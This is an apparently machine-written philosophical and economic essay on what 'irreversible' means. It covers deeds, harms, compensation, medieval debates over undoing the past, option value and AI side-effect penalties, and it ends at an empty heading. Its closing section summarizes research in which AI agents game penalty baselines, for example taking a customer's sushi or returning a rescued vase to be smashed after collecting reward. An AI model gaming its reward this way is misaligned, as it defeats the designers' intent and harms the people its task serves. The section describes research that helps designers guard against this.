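# What Counts as Irreversible: Deeds, Harms, Uncompensated Losses and What Acts Reveal

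## Four things that may resist being undone

People call an act irreversible when they think nobody can undo it or its effects. These are separate claims, but people conflate them in everyday speech. The word appears in environmental treaties, court orders, the economics of investment and talk about marriages. In most of these settings, people use it to warn others to take more care than they would with something they could take back. It may be impossible to undo the act itself, repair the damage, make amends, or return people to their ignorance of what the act revealed about the person who did it.

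An example shows how these differ. Your neighbour has a key to your flat. On Monday he takes your violin, worth $8,000, without asking and leaves it with a pawnbroker as security for a loan. On Friday he repays the loan, collects the violin undamaged and puts it back. You didn't open the violin case all week, so you never noticed it was gone.

The deed is the act as a dated event, apart from its later effects. Your neighbour pawned your violin on Monday, and nothing he did on Friday made this false. Judged by the harm, he reversed everything that mattered, because the violin is back. For losses, the question is whether you are worse off and, if so, whether anything could make up for it. A signal is an observable act from which others infer the agent's values or intentions. If you had come home early on Monday, you would have learned something about your neighbour, and you would still have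 known it on Friday.

Restoration means returning the affected thing or person to the state they were in, or would otherwise have been in. Compensation means giving the injured party something else that leaves them, in their own judgment, no worse off. Both require a baseline to compare the outcome with, which can be either the earlier state or the state that would have existed without the act. Suppose the violin burns in March and you get an equally good one in June. Compared with the earlier state, nothing is missing, because you again own what you owned in March. But if the violin had not been pawned, you would also have had three months of practice, which the new violin does not give you.

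### Four endings

Events after Monday could go differently. In one version, a fire at the pawnshop destroys the violin, and the neighbour either buys you another that is just as good or gives you $8,000 in cash. In another, the violin comes back on Friday as before, and you either find out what happened or never do.

| What happens | The deed | The harm | The uncompensated loss | The signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
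| Destroyed, then replaced by an equal violin | Irreversible | Reversed for your position as an owner, irreversible for that violin | Made good, unless that violin was special to you | Irreversible if you learn why you have a new violin |
| Destroyed, and you receive $8,000 | Irreversible | Irreversible: the violin is gone | Made good, if the money leaves you no worse off | Irreversible: he can hardly pay you without explaining |
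| Returned, and you learn of it | Irreversible | Reversed for the violin, perhaps not for your peace of mind | Perhaps some lost trust, for which money may or may not make up | Irreversible: you know |
| Returned, and you never learn | Irreversible | No material harm remains | No material loss remains | You have received none |

Under the deed account, the answer is the same in every row because only what happened on Monday counts. The other accounts need more care, and the replacement violin is the awkward case for the harm account. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, a paper on how to judge lasting damage to communities, distinguish things people value as means from things they value for themselves. If you want a violin only to play it, any available instrument that plays as well will substitute for it. Things valued for themselves have no substitute. The paper's example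 is the Eiffel Tower, which engineers could rebuild without giving people back the tower they cared about. A violin can be valued either way. If your grandmother played it for forty years, it may be irreplaceable, meaning that an equally good instrument would not fully carry its value.

Money does not restore what you lost, though it may still compensate you. In an example Pols and Romijn borrow, a loaf of bread may compensate you for the loss of a glass of water, though it is no substitute for the water. So when the neighbour pays, the harm can be irreversible even though no loss remains. Whether a loss remains depends on you. If no available compensation would suffice, the loss is incompensable. If the neighbour simply hasn't paid, the loss is uncompensated, and he could still compensate you by paying.

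The two endings in which you get the violin back differ only in what you know. If you find out, the neighbour's later conduct can add to your evidence about him, but it cannot remove the evidence from that week. If you never find out, you have nothing to infer from. The pawnbroker saw the transaction but thought the violin was the neighbour's own. One could still say that the neighbour did you an expressive harm, which lies in the attitude an act expresses rather than in its material effects. You also ran a risk all week without agreeing to it, and the fire in the other endings shows that the risk was real.

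### Two senses of "irreversible action"

The phrase "irreversible action" can mean either a past event that nobody can alter or an act that removes later choices.

If "irreversible" means only that a past event cannot be changed, every action is irreversible. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough, as doing precisely what it does. A couple who spend July in Greece cannot afterwards have spent that July elsewhere, and two people who marry will have been married for a time, even if divorce is easy. Sunstein finds this sense unhelpful for environmental policy because it makes a game of tennis on a working afternoon as irreversible as the loss of a species. Pols and Romijn reject it from the start because they want a definition on which some changes are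 irreversible and others are not. For the same reason, they reject the opposite extreme, on which nothing is irreversible because people could in principle repair anything, given unlimited time, energy and resources.

The other sense of irreversibility concerns what an agent can still do. If we leave an old redwood forest standing, we can still fell it later, but once we fell it we can no longer preserve it. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open when one expects to learn more before making it.

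The violin shows how much the two senses differ. A pawned item can be recovered, at least until the repayment date. So on Monday evening the pawning was already irreversible as an event, but the neighbour could still choose to fetch the violin. Selling it outright would have removed that choice, and the fire would have removed it without any further act on his part.

### Five questions that complete the word

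"Reversible", like "nearby", is incomplete on its own. To call a change reversible, one must specify what is to be reversed, to which baseline, by whom, within what time and at what cost.

- What? A government can remove the highway it built in May but, as Sunstein notes, it cannot put the land to some other use in that same May.
- To which baseline? Carbon removal might bring the climate to where it would have stood had emissions never exceeded a target, and still leave it warmer than it was at the outset.
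- By whom? A single citizen cannot undo a new law, Pols and Romijn point out, but the government can.
- Within what time? The same paper mentions 99-year leases on Tanzanian land, which a country can wait out and the farmers who used the land cannot.
- At what cost? A firm can sell its office computers again, usually for much less than it paid.

Disputes that seem factual often come from leaving one of these unspecified. Writers already disagree about what is reversed. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, each of which applies to its own range of things. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defined reversibility functionally, as the ability to maintain and restore a system's performance. Pols and Romijn object that a purely functional definition overlooks things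 people value for themselves, such as holy places. If another large herbivore took over the Javan rhinoceros's role in its ecosystem, the ecosystem might work as before even though the rhinoceros was gone.

*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions that use different baselines. One group of climate scientists asks whether the climate returns to its initial state. Another asks only whether it ends up within the normal variation of a reference path with the same total emissions but no temporary excess. The second group warns that this test does not measure the climate change already built into the reference path. An outcome could therefore pass the test even if the climate did not return to its initial state.

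Whether a change counts as irreversible can also depend on the timescale chosen. Buhr and colleagues compare two glossaries from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The Fifth Assessment Report calls a changed state irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself took. The Sixth instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". A change that builds up over three centuries and would take three centuries to heal is not irreversible by the older definition, but by the newer one it is irreversible for anyone whose interest runs to fifty years. The answer then depends on whose interest sets the timescale, and researchers may think in centuries while the managers of a forest or a river think in years and decades.

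Considering the cost of reversal makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Sunstein suggests that there may be no line between the reversible and the irreversible, only a continuum based on what it would take to return to the earlier state. People can restore some lost forests at great expense, but they cannot bring back the two hundred people whom air pollution kills in a year. Verbruggen also describes reversibility as a scale, which runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end.

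Pols and Romijn define a change as irreversible for a party if three conditions hold: its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to think non-substitutable (or creates something with no functional equivalent). An orchestra with an instrument fund can replace the burnt violin without the neighbour's help, so for the orchestra the change is reversible. For a student who will never again have $8,000 and has no other means of playing, the same fire may be irreversible. If the violin was her grandmother's and she valued it for that, money would not make the loss reversible. The answer therefore depends on the victim's money as well as her attachments. Pols and Romijn intend this, because their definition is meant to describe how things stand for a particular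 party.

### The caution that attaches to the word

What counts as irreversible matters in law. Many treaties and statutes single out irreversible risks for extra precautions, as Sunstein (2006) notes with approval in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, refers to "serious or irreversible damage". The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. American courts refuse a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation until the case is decided, unless the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely without it.

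People reason similarly in their private lives. Sunstein remarks that where law or custom makes divorce difficult, couples will go to far greater lengths to keep their freedom before they marry. But permanence alone does not justify this caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody proposes special measures to prevent it, and an education may be irreversible too, though most people are glad to have one.

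Writers who rely on the idea of irreversibility often leave it undefined. Sunstein called it "poorly defined" in his paper on environmental harm and repeated the complaint in *Irreversibility* (2010), where his discussion includes antibiotics and avian flu. Buhr and colleagues later found 91 environmental science articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part in the argument or the findings, and 74.7% of them offered no explicit definition of either.

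Courts, too, can mix different accounts of irreversibility. In 1987 the US Supreme Court refused to presume irreparable harm in environmental cases, but it added that money can seldom remedy environmental injury adequately and that such injury is often permanent or at least long-lasting. The first point is about compensation and the second is about restoration, but the court called both "irreparable". *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) separates them. A loss may be irreparable because nothing will bring back the earlier state, because what people can do is not enough, or perhaps because outsiders can never know whether it is enough. The neighbour who gives you $8,000 for a burnt violin is an outsider, and so is a judge who has to set the sum.

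## Why no deed can be undone

The neighbour can return the violin, pay for it or apologise, but he cannot make it true that he left it alone on Monday. On the deed account, that alone makes the act irreversible, regardless of its size or effects.

The classic statement that no deed can be undone is a line by the Athenian tragic poet Agathon, which Aristotle quotes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.2). Agathon wrote that "of this alone even a god is deprived", meaning the power to make what has been done never to have happened. Aristotle quotes the line while explaining what people make decisions about. He observes that nobody decides to have sacked Troy, because we deliberate only about future events that may or may not happen.

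Thomas Aquinas argued in *Whether God can make the past not to have been*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, that changing the past would involve a contradiction. Saying that Socrates sat and did not sit is as contradictory as saying that he is sitting and not sitting. Omnipotence does not extend to contradictions, so God's inability to change the past is not a weakness. Raising the dead is easier by this measure, because it exceeds the powers of nature but involves no contradiction.

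### Peter Damian's two questions

Two centuries earlier, the monk and Church reformer Peter Damian worked through the problem in a letter to Abbot Desiderius of Monte Cassino, dated early in 1065. The two had argued over a meal about a remark by Jerome, one of the Church Fathers, that God "cannot raise up a virgin after her fall". In *Selections from his Letter on Divine Omnipotence*, Damian recalls that he disliked hearing anyone say so lightly that God is unable to do something. Desiderius defended Jerome and ended by claiming that God cannot do it only because he does not want to. Damian replied that, by this reasoning, God cannot do anything he does not in fact do. He could not make it rain on a dry day, although even human beings can do things they leave undone.

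Damian then needed a test for what an omnipotent God can do, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Damian*, he asked whether the thing is good. God cannot lie, because lying is evil, but being unable to do evil is not a lack of power. Damian took it for granted that losing virginity is an evil and regaining it a good, so he concluded that God can restore it. A reader who rejects that premise can substitute health or life for virginity without affecting the argument that follows.

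Damian distinguishes two senses of restoring virginity. In the first, a woman regains merit by returning to God. He notes that Paul called the Christians of Corinth a virgin, although many of them were married. The second is physical, and Damian thinks it mad to doubt that whoever made the body can mend it, however many husbands the woman has had.

Neither kind of restoration removes anything from the past. Damian compares the bodily miracle with the raising of Lazarus in the Gospel of John. Lazarus lives again, but he did die. Damian's other comparison is with closing a door. The door is shut again, as it was at first, but it is still true that somebody opened it.

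Some of the monks then asked the harder question of whether God, who can certainly destroy Rome, can also make it true that nobody ever founded it.

Damian's first answer is that the puzzle applies equally to the present and the future. Whatever was necessarily was, just as whatever is necessarily is, as long as it is, and whatever will be necessarily will be. A man may or may not go riding today, but if it is true that he will, it follows that he will. If this necessity limited God, it would leave him powerless over the present and the future as well as the past. Some thirty years later, Anselm of Canterbury called it subsequent necessity, meaning that it follows from a thing's being so and does not cause it to be so.

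Irreversibility is therefore hard to base on logic alone. If "what was, was" makes last July's holiday irreversible, then "what will be, will be" makes next July's irreversible before it happens. Aquinas's article distinguishes the past from the future in its reply to the objection that God's power never lessens. Before Socrates ran, it was possible that he would not run. Once he has run, that is no longer possible, and the change is in the thing to be done, since God's power is the same as before. So a deed is irreversible, in this sense, because there was a time when someone could have refrained from it and that time is over.

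Damian's main answer appeals to God's will. In his view, God sees all times together in an unchanging present, his plan does not change, and he will always have made what he has made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mistakes in some passages in O.J. Blum's translation*, a list of corrections to an English version of the letter, translates the central sentence as saying that God has given things "such a force to exist" that once they have existed, they cannot not have existed. Damian therefore saw the unchangeable past as an expression of God's power.

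Damian's account is weaker for evil deeds, because he held that evil is strictly nothing. An evil deed, he wrote, "must be said not to have been". This is awkward, since wrongs are the deeds people most want undone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view here as blurry. Aquinas is clearer. He says God can remove all corruption from a woman's mind and body, but cannot remove the fact that she was once corrupt, or the fact that a sinner sinned. Aquinas also gives Jerome's remark as a claim about the past, that God cannot make a corrupted thing not to have been corrupted, whereas the version Damian quotes is about restoration.

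### The dispute over passage 612A–B

Damian nonetheless gained a reputation for holding that God can break the principle of non-contradiction, that nothing can both be so and not be so. This reputation goes back to the German scholar J. A. Endres, who published his main studies in 1906 and 1910 and relied on a single passage (612A–B). Damian grants there that nature cannot make a violated woman intact again, and that the same thing cannot both have happened and not have happened. He then writes that "this impossibility" holds for nature, with its limited means, but that nobody should apply it to God. Endres took "this impossibility" to mean the contradiction, and so read Damian as treating non-contradiction as a law of nature that God can set aside.

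Damian says that God can restore a woman's virginity, and the comparison with Lazarus shows that the restoration he had in mind deletes nothing from her past. One possible argument for Endres's conclusion that Damian must accept contradictions therefore fails. It assumes that God would have to delete whatever ended her virginity, and deleting past events involves a contradiction.

Toivo Holopainen, who wrote the encyclopedia's list of corrections, proposed in 1996 that "this impossibility" may refer to restoring virginity. The context gives this reading some support, since Damian goes on to list miracles that break the ordinary laws of nature, none of which changes the past, and concludes again that God can restore a virgin. Elsewhere Damian says that anyone who suggests God might unmake what he has made deserves branding, not a reply. Limonta (2021), in *Undoing the Past*, points to another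 clue. Damian writes that his opponents bring in the question about the past *quasi consequenter*, "as if it followed", and Limonta takes this as a jab at logicians who ran the two questions together. In Limonta's view, restoring virginity would take a miracle that overrides the laws of nature, while making what happened not have happened would be a contradiction.

The recent commentators surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree about how to read 612A–B. None of them finds Endres's conclusions justified, though Bauke-Ruegg comes fairly close to his view. According to the entry, the passage is too ambiguous to support any substantial claim about what Damian believed. That seems right, and it is enough reason to reject Endres's conclusions, since he had little other evidence.

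Damian is partly to blame for the confusion. Near the end of the letter he adds an argument for readers whom his main answer has not satisfied. He argues that God's power never changes, so if God was able to prevent Rome's founding before Rome existed, he "is able" to prevent it now. Damian explains that "is able" is the proper way to speak of an eternal being, while people who live in time should say "was able". The claim then means only that God could have chosen a different history. Many selections from the letter print this argument and omit most of the main one, so Damian seems to say in them that God can undo the founding of Rome.

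### The objection that everything is irreversible

If not even God can undo a deed, the deed account is secure, but it may be useless because it makes every deed irreversible. Sunstein's examples of a Greek holiday and a game of tennis show that anyone can make an act irreversible by including its date in the description. The neighbour reversed his parting with the violin when he got it back on Friday, but he could not reverse the act described as "parting with the violin on Monday". Sunstein adds that the destruction of a rock or a refrigerator is irreversible, just as a living creature's death is.

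Doing nothing is irreversible too. Sunstein notes that if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil people might have had in those years will not be available then. An official told to avoid irreversible decisions could then neither approve the project nor postpone it. Because the word "irreversible" would apply to every option, it could not help the official choose between them.

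This objection is decisive against using the deed account as a guide to caution, but it does not show that the fixity of the past is unimportant. All patients are mortal, so a doctor cannot use mortality to decide whom to treat first, but it still matters a good deal to each patient. Similarly, a defender of the deed account can admit that fixity does not distinguish one act from another and still hold that the fixity of a wrong act affects how the people involved should live afterwards.

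### Remorse, forgiveness and agent-regret

According to De Warren's (2015) review of *The Bad Conscience* (1933), the French philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch connects the irreversible with regret and the irrevocable with remorse. Someone who misses his childhood suffers from the irreversible. The years went by, as they do for everybody, and in Jankélévitch's words "time alone is guilty, but not me". Someone who betrayed a friend suffers from the irrevocable, because he himself did what he cannot undo.

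This offers an answer to the tennis example. The player's afternoon is gone, like everyone else's. He has reason for remorse only if he did wrong by playing, perhaps because he had promised to drive a friend to hospital. The past is equally fixed in both versions, so its fixity cannot be what makes the second one worse. But it does explain why the man who broke his promise, having had complete control over whether to play, now has none over whether he played. Jankélévitch compares such a person to the sorcerer's apprentice, who could start the magic but not stop it.

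Jankélévitch distrusted consolation, and thought that much of religion and moral exhortation offers "compensation for what cannot be compensated". He considered it immoral to forget a wrong and impossible to repair one, so he turned to remorse. As de Warren presents it, a wrongdoer who feels remorse acknowledges the misdeed and breaks its hold on him from within. Remorse then leads him through repentance and penitence towards other people, whose love can help him recover. This changes the wrongdoer but not what he did. Forgiveness doesn't undo the deed either. In *Forgiveness*, Jankélévitch (1967) describes it as behaving towards the offender as if he had never committed the act, while still accepting that he did, and without forgetting the act or explaining it away.

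Hannah Arendt made irreversibility central to her account of action in *The Human Condition* (1958). She argues that people can destroy the things they make but cannot undo what their actions start among other people. Damian had made a similar distinction between destroying Rome and undoing its foundation. People also act without knowing what the consequences will be. Her remedy is forgiveness, which releases the agent from the consequences of what he did. Without it, one deed could define the rest of a person's life, and she too gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice. Nobody can forgive himself, so the remedy depends on others.

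For Arendt, forgiveness breaks the sequence of injury and revenge and lets both parties begin something new, though she did not think it extended to extreme crimes. She is therefore concerned less with the fact that the deed occurred than with how it affects what happens next. Her claim is weaker than Jankélévitch's and easier to defend, because people can give or withhold a release from consequences. Others describe forgiveness as a response to the message a wrong conveys, a view that belongs with the question of what acts show about people.

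Both writers are chiefly concerned with wrongdoing. In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams considers a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any bystander will regret the death, but the driver will also feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a person can feel only about his own actions. It often brings a wish to make amends, even if the driver can offer only a gesture. Friends will rightly tell him that he was not to blame, but Williams remarks that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily and felt no worse than a bystander.

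In an earlier essay, *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams made the related point that an agent facing a moral conflict can choose correctly and still have something to answer for. A doctor who breaks a promise to her son in order to treat an emergency is right to go, but the promise still binds her even though the emergency mattered more, and she owes the boy an explanation and perhaps an apology. Philosophers call what she still owes a moral remainder.

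In the *Ethics*, Spinoza denies that repentance is a virtue and says that whoever repents is twice wretched, first through the deed and then through the grief over it. If nobody can undo the deed, the grief looks like a second loss. Williams's examples are only a partial answer. Agent-regret can lead the driver to visit the child's parents, and the doctor's sense of a remainder leads her to apologize to her son, so such feelings sometimes do good. The objection still holds when there is nobody left to visit and nothing left to offer, unless a feeling can be appropriate without doing any good.

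### Whether the deed matters in itself

Living people feel remorse, give forgiveness and owe apologies. A sceptic may conclude that the deed itself no longer matters, only what people now feel and owe because of it. On this view, if the painful memories could be healed and everything owed were given, there would be nothing left to worry about.

One way to test this is to imagine two drivers who feel the same remorse. One killed a child, and the other falsely remembers doing so after a head injury. If only present feelings counted, their situations would be alike, and a pill that removed the remorse would be an equally good remedy for both. But the second driver needs someone to tell him that it never happened. Once he believes this, he has nothing to feel remorse for and owes the family nothing. Nobody can truthfully tell the first driver the same. At a minimum, the deed matters because it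 determines whether the remorse is a response to something that happened or a mistake.

Forgetting gives a similar result. Suppose the neighbour had an accident on Saturday and lost all memory of the week. He would no longer feel guilty, and it might be cruel to reproach him. Still, if you showed him the pawnbroker's receipt, he could reasonably think that he owed you an apology, and he would have owed it before he saw the receipt. He would owe it because he did it and it was your violin, whether or not either of you had this in mind.

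So the sceptic is wrong if "present relation" means what people now think and feel. If it means one person's standing as wrongdoer and another's as victim, the sceptic has a better case, because every example so far involves somebody who could still apologise, forgive or at least find out. The harder case is a wrong that no one remembers, whose author and victim are both long dead. Jankélévitch thought it still mattered that such a wrong had been done. In *Death* (1966) he writes of an unknown girl whom the Nazis tortured and killed at Auschwitz. He argues that a world in which she lived will always differ from one in which she did not, and that forgetting her cannot reduce her to nothing. The same permanence that torments the wrongdoer therefore protects the victim, because her killers could not make it true that she had never lived.

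Jankélévitch's claim is moving, and its factual part is true. But he does not show that the permanence has value when there is no one for whom it could have any. People who already believe that the dead have claims on us will probably accept that it does. Others will find more conviction than argument here, and a sceptic can reply that people who read about the girl today also stand in a relation to her.

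## Acts that close off later choices

On a forward-looking account, an act is irreversible when it greatly reduces what people can choose later. Unlike the fact that the past cannot be changed, this account can guide someone who has yet to act, because they can ask what each option would leave people free to do afterwards.

Two papers brought the idea into economics in 1974. The French economist Claude Henry called a decision irreversible if it significantly reduces the variety of future choices for a long time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that transforms a natural area and permanently removes the benefits of preserving it. Henry's definition is broader. If a government leases a valley to a quarry company for thirty years and the valley recovers afterwards, the decision is irreversible in Henry's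 sense but not in Arrow and Fisher's. Henry's "significantly" and "for a long time" also allow for degrees of irreversibility.

A planner who doesn't know what a forest will be worth in twenty years might use the average of its possible values and pick the plan with the higher total. Both papers showed that this method favours the irreversible plan too often, because it leaves out what the planner may learn before the next decision. This is true even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that, in the cases they had in mind, an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity somewhat.

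### The valley

Suppose a government can develop a valley now or preserve it for the time being. Developing it now yields $10 million in each of two periods. Preserving it yields $6 million in the first period. In the second, a preserved valley yields $30 million if it turns out to contain a medically valuable plant (probability 0.3) and $2 million if it doesn't. If the government preserves the valley at first, it can still develop it in the second period, which would yield $10 million in that period.

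| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve throughout, learning nothing | 6 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4 | 16.4 |
| Preserve, learn about the plant, then choose | 6 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 | 22 |
| Develop now, learn, and undo the development free of charge if the plant is there | 10 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 | 26 |

A planner who works only with averages values developing the valley at 20 and preserving it at 16.4, and so develops it. But if botanists will finish a survey before the second period, preserving the valley is worth 22, because the government can still develop it if they find nothing. The quasi-option value is the difference between 22 and 16.4, which is 5.6. All of it comes from the case in which there is no plant. That case has a probability of 0.7, and in it the government gains 8 by developing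 the valley, collecting 10 instead of 2. Without the quasi-option value, preserving is worth 3.6 less than developing immediately, so adding 5.6 makes it worth only 2 more.

If the government could undo the development free of charge, it should develop at once, because it would collect 10 in the first period instead of 6 and still have both choices in the second. The survey would be just as useful, but the government would have no reason to wait for it.

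Between these extremes, the choice depends on the cost of restoration. If the government can restore the valley, including the plant, for 5, developing first is worth 24.5 and the government should still go ahead. Waiting becomes the better plan once restoration costs more than about 13.3, but restoring the valley for the plant remains worthwhile until the cost exceeds 20. So development can be irreversible enough to justify waiting even when restoration is possible and would sometimes be worth its price.

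The case for waiting also depends on the survey. If the botanists have only an even chance of finishing in time, preserving is worth 19.2 and the government should develop. If they could find the plant only by digging up the valley, they would learn nothing by waiting.

Information is also not worth waiting for if it would not change what anyone does. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, consider a society that is using up a fixed stock, such as oil, without knowing how much later generations will want it. At some unknown date, the benefit people get from any given amount of oil will rise or fall by some proportion. If the possible rise and fall balance on average, the best rate of use is the same as if tastes never changed. After the change, people should spread the remaining oil over time in the same way whether they value it more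 or less, because multiplying every benefit by the same number leaves the best plan unchanged. But for a forest, which people value standing as well as felled, uncertainty about future tastes can justify preserving either more or less, depending on the details.

Economists have also asked whether the result holds when planners can develop part of a valley, and when benefits don't rise in proportion to the area. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it fails when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

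### Money a firm cannot get back

The same reasoning applies to ordinary business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investment spending is largely irreversible because it is a sunk cost, meaning money a firm cannot recover if it changes its mind. A steel plant is useful only for making steel, so if demand for steel collapses, the owner will struggle to sell the plant for anything near its cost. But firms can usually delay investing, and they may learn about prices and costs while they wait.

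Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their main example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600 on average, so a firm following the textbook rule of making any investment with a positive expected return would build it. But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen can expect about $773. If the firm could always sell the factory for what it paid, it would do better to build at once and sell if the price fell.

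Dixit and Pindyck's firm is protecting its own money and the government in the valley is protecting something that many people would miss, but their calculations have the same form. People make similar ones in private life. Sunstein mentions investors who buy land with gold deposits that are too expensive to mine, in case mining becomes cheaper, and people who would go to great lengths to keep the option of having another child, although they are not at all sure that they want one. A loss can therefore be irreversible in this sense whether or not the lost thing was special. Sunstein has a separate conception of irreversibility for losses that differ in kind from anything money buys.

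### Precautions sink costs too

Preserving the valley is both the cautious choice and the one that keeps options open, partly because it costs only the income forgone and the government can stop whenever it likes. Many other precautions are harder to reverse. A country that closes its coal-fired power stations early and builds replacements cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild.

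Sunstein contrasts two attitudes to climate change. Some people want to "wait and learn", doing more research before governments spend heavily on cutting emissions. Others want to "act, then learn", because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and waiting may itself be the irreversible choice. Sunstein supports spending extra to keep options open, but he acknowledges that precautions can also use up resources irreversibly. He draws on Anthony Fisher, who returned to the question years after his paper with Arrow and did not think it was clear what the argument for keeping options open implied for climate policy. It might justify investing sooner, to keep the option of preventing severe damage, or later, to avoid sinking money into controls that prove unnecessary.

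Suppose a government can take a precaution against warming at an unrecoverable cost of 12. Acting now prevents damage worth 50 if warming is severe, which has a probability of 0.3, and damage worth 2 if it is mild. Acting now is therefore worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 2 − 12, or 4.4. A government that waits will act only if it learns that warming is severe. If late action would still prevent damage worth 40, waiting is worth 0.3 × (40 − 12), or 8.4, and the government should wait. If late action would prevent damage worth only 20, waiting is worth 2.4, and the government should act now.

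The answer depends on how much damage people can still prevent after a delay, which is a question for climate science and economics. Sunstein cites a 2000 estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the net loss from delaying emissions cuts by ten years was "trivially small". Writing in 2008, he thought fewer people favoured delay each year. People who accept this estimate and people who reject it could both accept the reasoning about the valley. They would disagree about which option does more to close off the others, and calling either option irreversible would not settle that.

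### Choices that change the chooser

In the cases so far, people learn new facts and judge them by the values they already have. The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit was interested in choices that can change those values, such as whether to marry, emigrate or have a child. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she used the term "big decision" only for a choice that is likely to transform the person who makes it and that they cannot revoke. The person knows this when choosing, and the alternative they rejected continues to matter to them afterwards.

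One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring by his earlier standards, and was happy. He hardly missed the evenings out that his earlier self would have considered a heavy loss. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that there was any neutral standpoint from which to judge which self was right, and so whether the decision was rational.

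In the model with the oil, later generations' tastes change whatever the present generation does, whereas the man's tastes would change because of his decision. This makes it hard to do a calculation like the one for the valley, because he would need to know whose values should set the equivalents of 30 and 2. Waiting may not help him much. He can observe his friends, but he may only be able to find out what being a parent would be like for him by becoming one, and the delay may eventually close off the option of having children.

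Closing off choices is sometimes the purpose of a big decision. A promise of marriage is worth more to the other person if the person making it cannot easily withdraw. The couple give up options in exchange for this security, but the fact that an act leaves someone with fewer choices doesn't by itself show that they have reason to avoid it.

### Counting what an agent can still reach

Researchers who train AI systems needed a more exact version of the forward-looking account. They wanted a robot carrying a box across a room to avoid breaking a vase on the way, without anyone having to list every object it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, working at the AI company DeepMind, proposed to measure how many situations an agent has made harder or impossible to bring about. They called the measure relative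 reachability:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

A state is a complete description of how things stand in the agent's surroundings. Here $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, and $s'_t$ is the baseline state. $S$ is the set of all possible states, $|S|$ is the number of them, and $s$ stands for each in turn. $R(x; y)$ expresses how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

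$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x; y)}\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under that policy. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over anything left to chance, and $\max_\pi$ selects the best policy. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is above 0 and at most 1. If it is 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. If it is 1, distance makes no difference, and $R$ is the agent's best chance of ever reaching $y$.

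The measure averages, over all possible states, how much harder each state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so gains cannot cancel losses. The designers then multiply the average by a weight, $\beta$, and subtract the result from the agent's reward for its task. With a suitable weight, a robot will walk round a vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

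Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else about the room matters. There are four possible states, and an agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so its penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and its penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in either case, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

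Relative reachability improves on this, though perhaps less than it seems to. In a room with a hundred vases, the same arithmetic gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and just under 1 for breaking them all. The penalty for the first vase is so high because half of all possible arrangements include it intact, and the formula weights every arrangement equally.

The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away, because the customer will otherwise make that state unreachable by eating it. The baseline can instead be the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. But an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may then collect its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because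 the vase would have broken without the agent. The paper's solution is a stepwise baseline, which compares the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

In tests on small grid-based puzzles, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all these kinds of bad behaviour. Under every baseline, the simpler measure led the agent to push a box irretrievably into a corner when it could have pushed it aside. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is impractical for anything much larger than these puzzles.

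### The bucket of water

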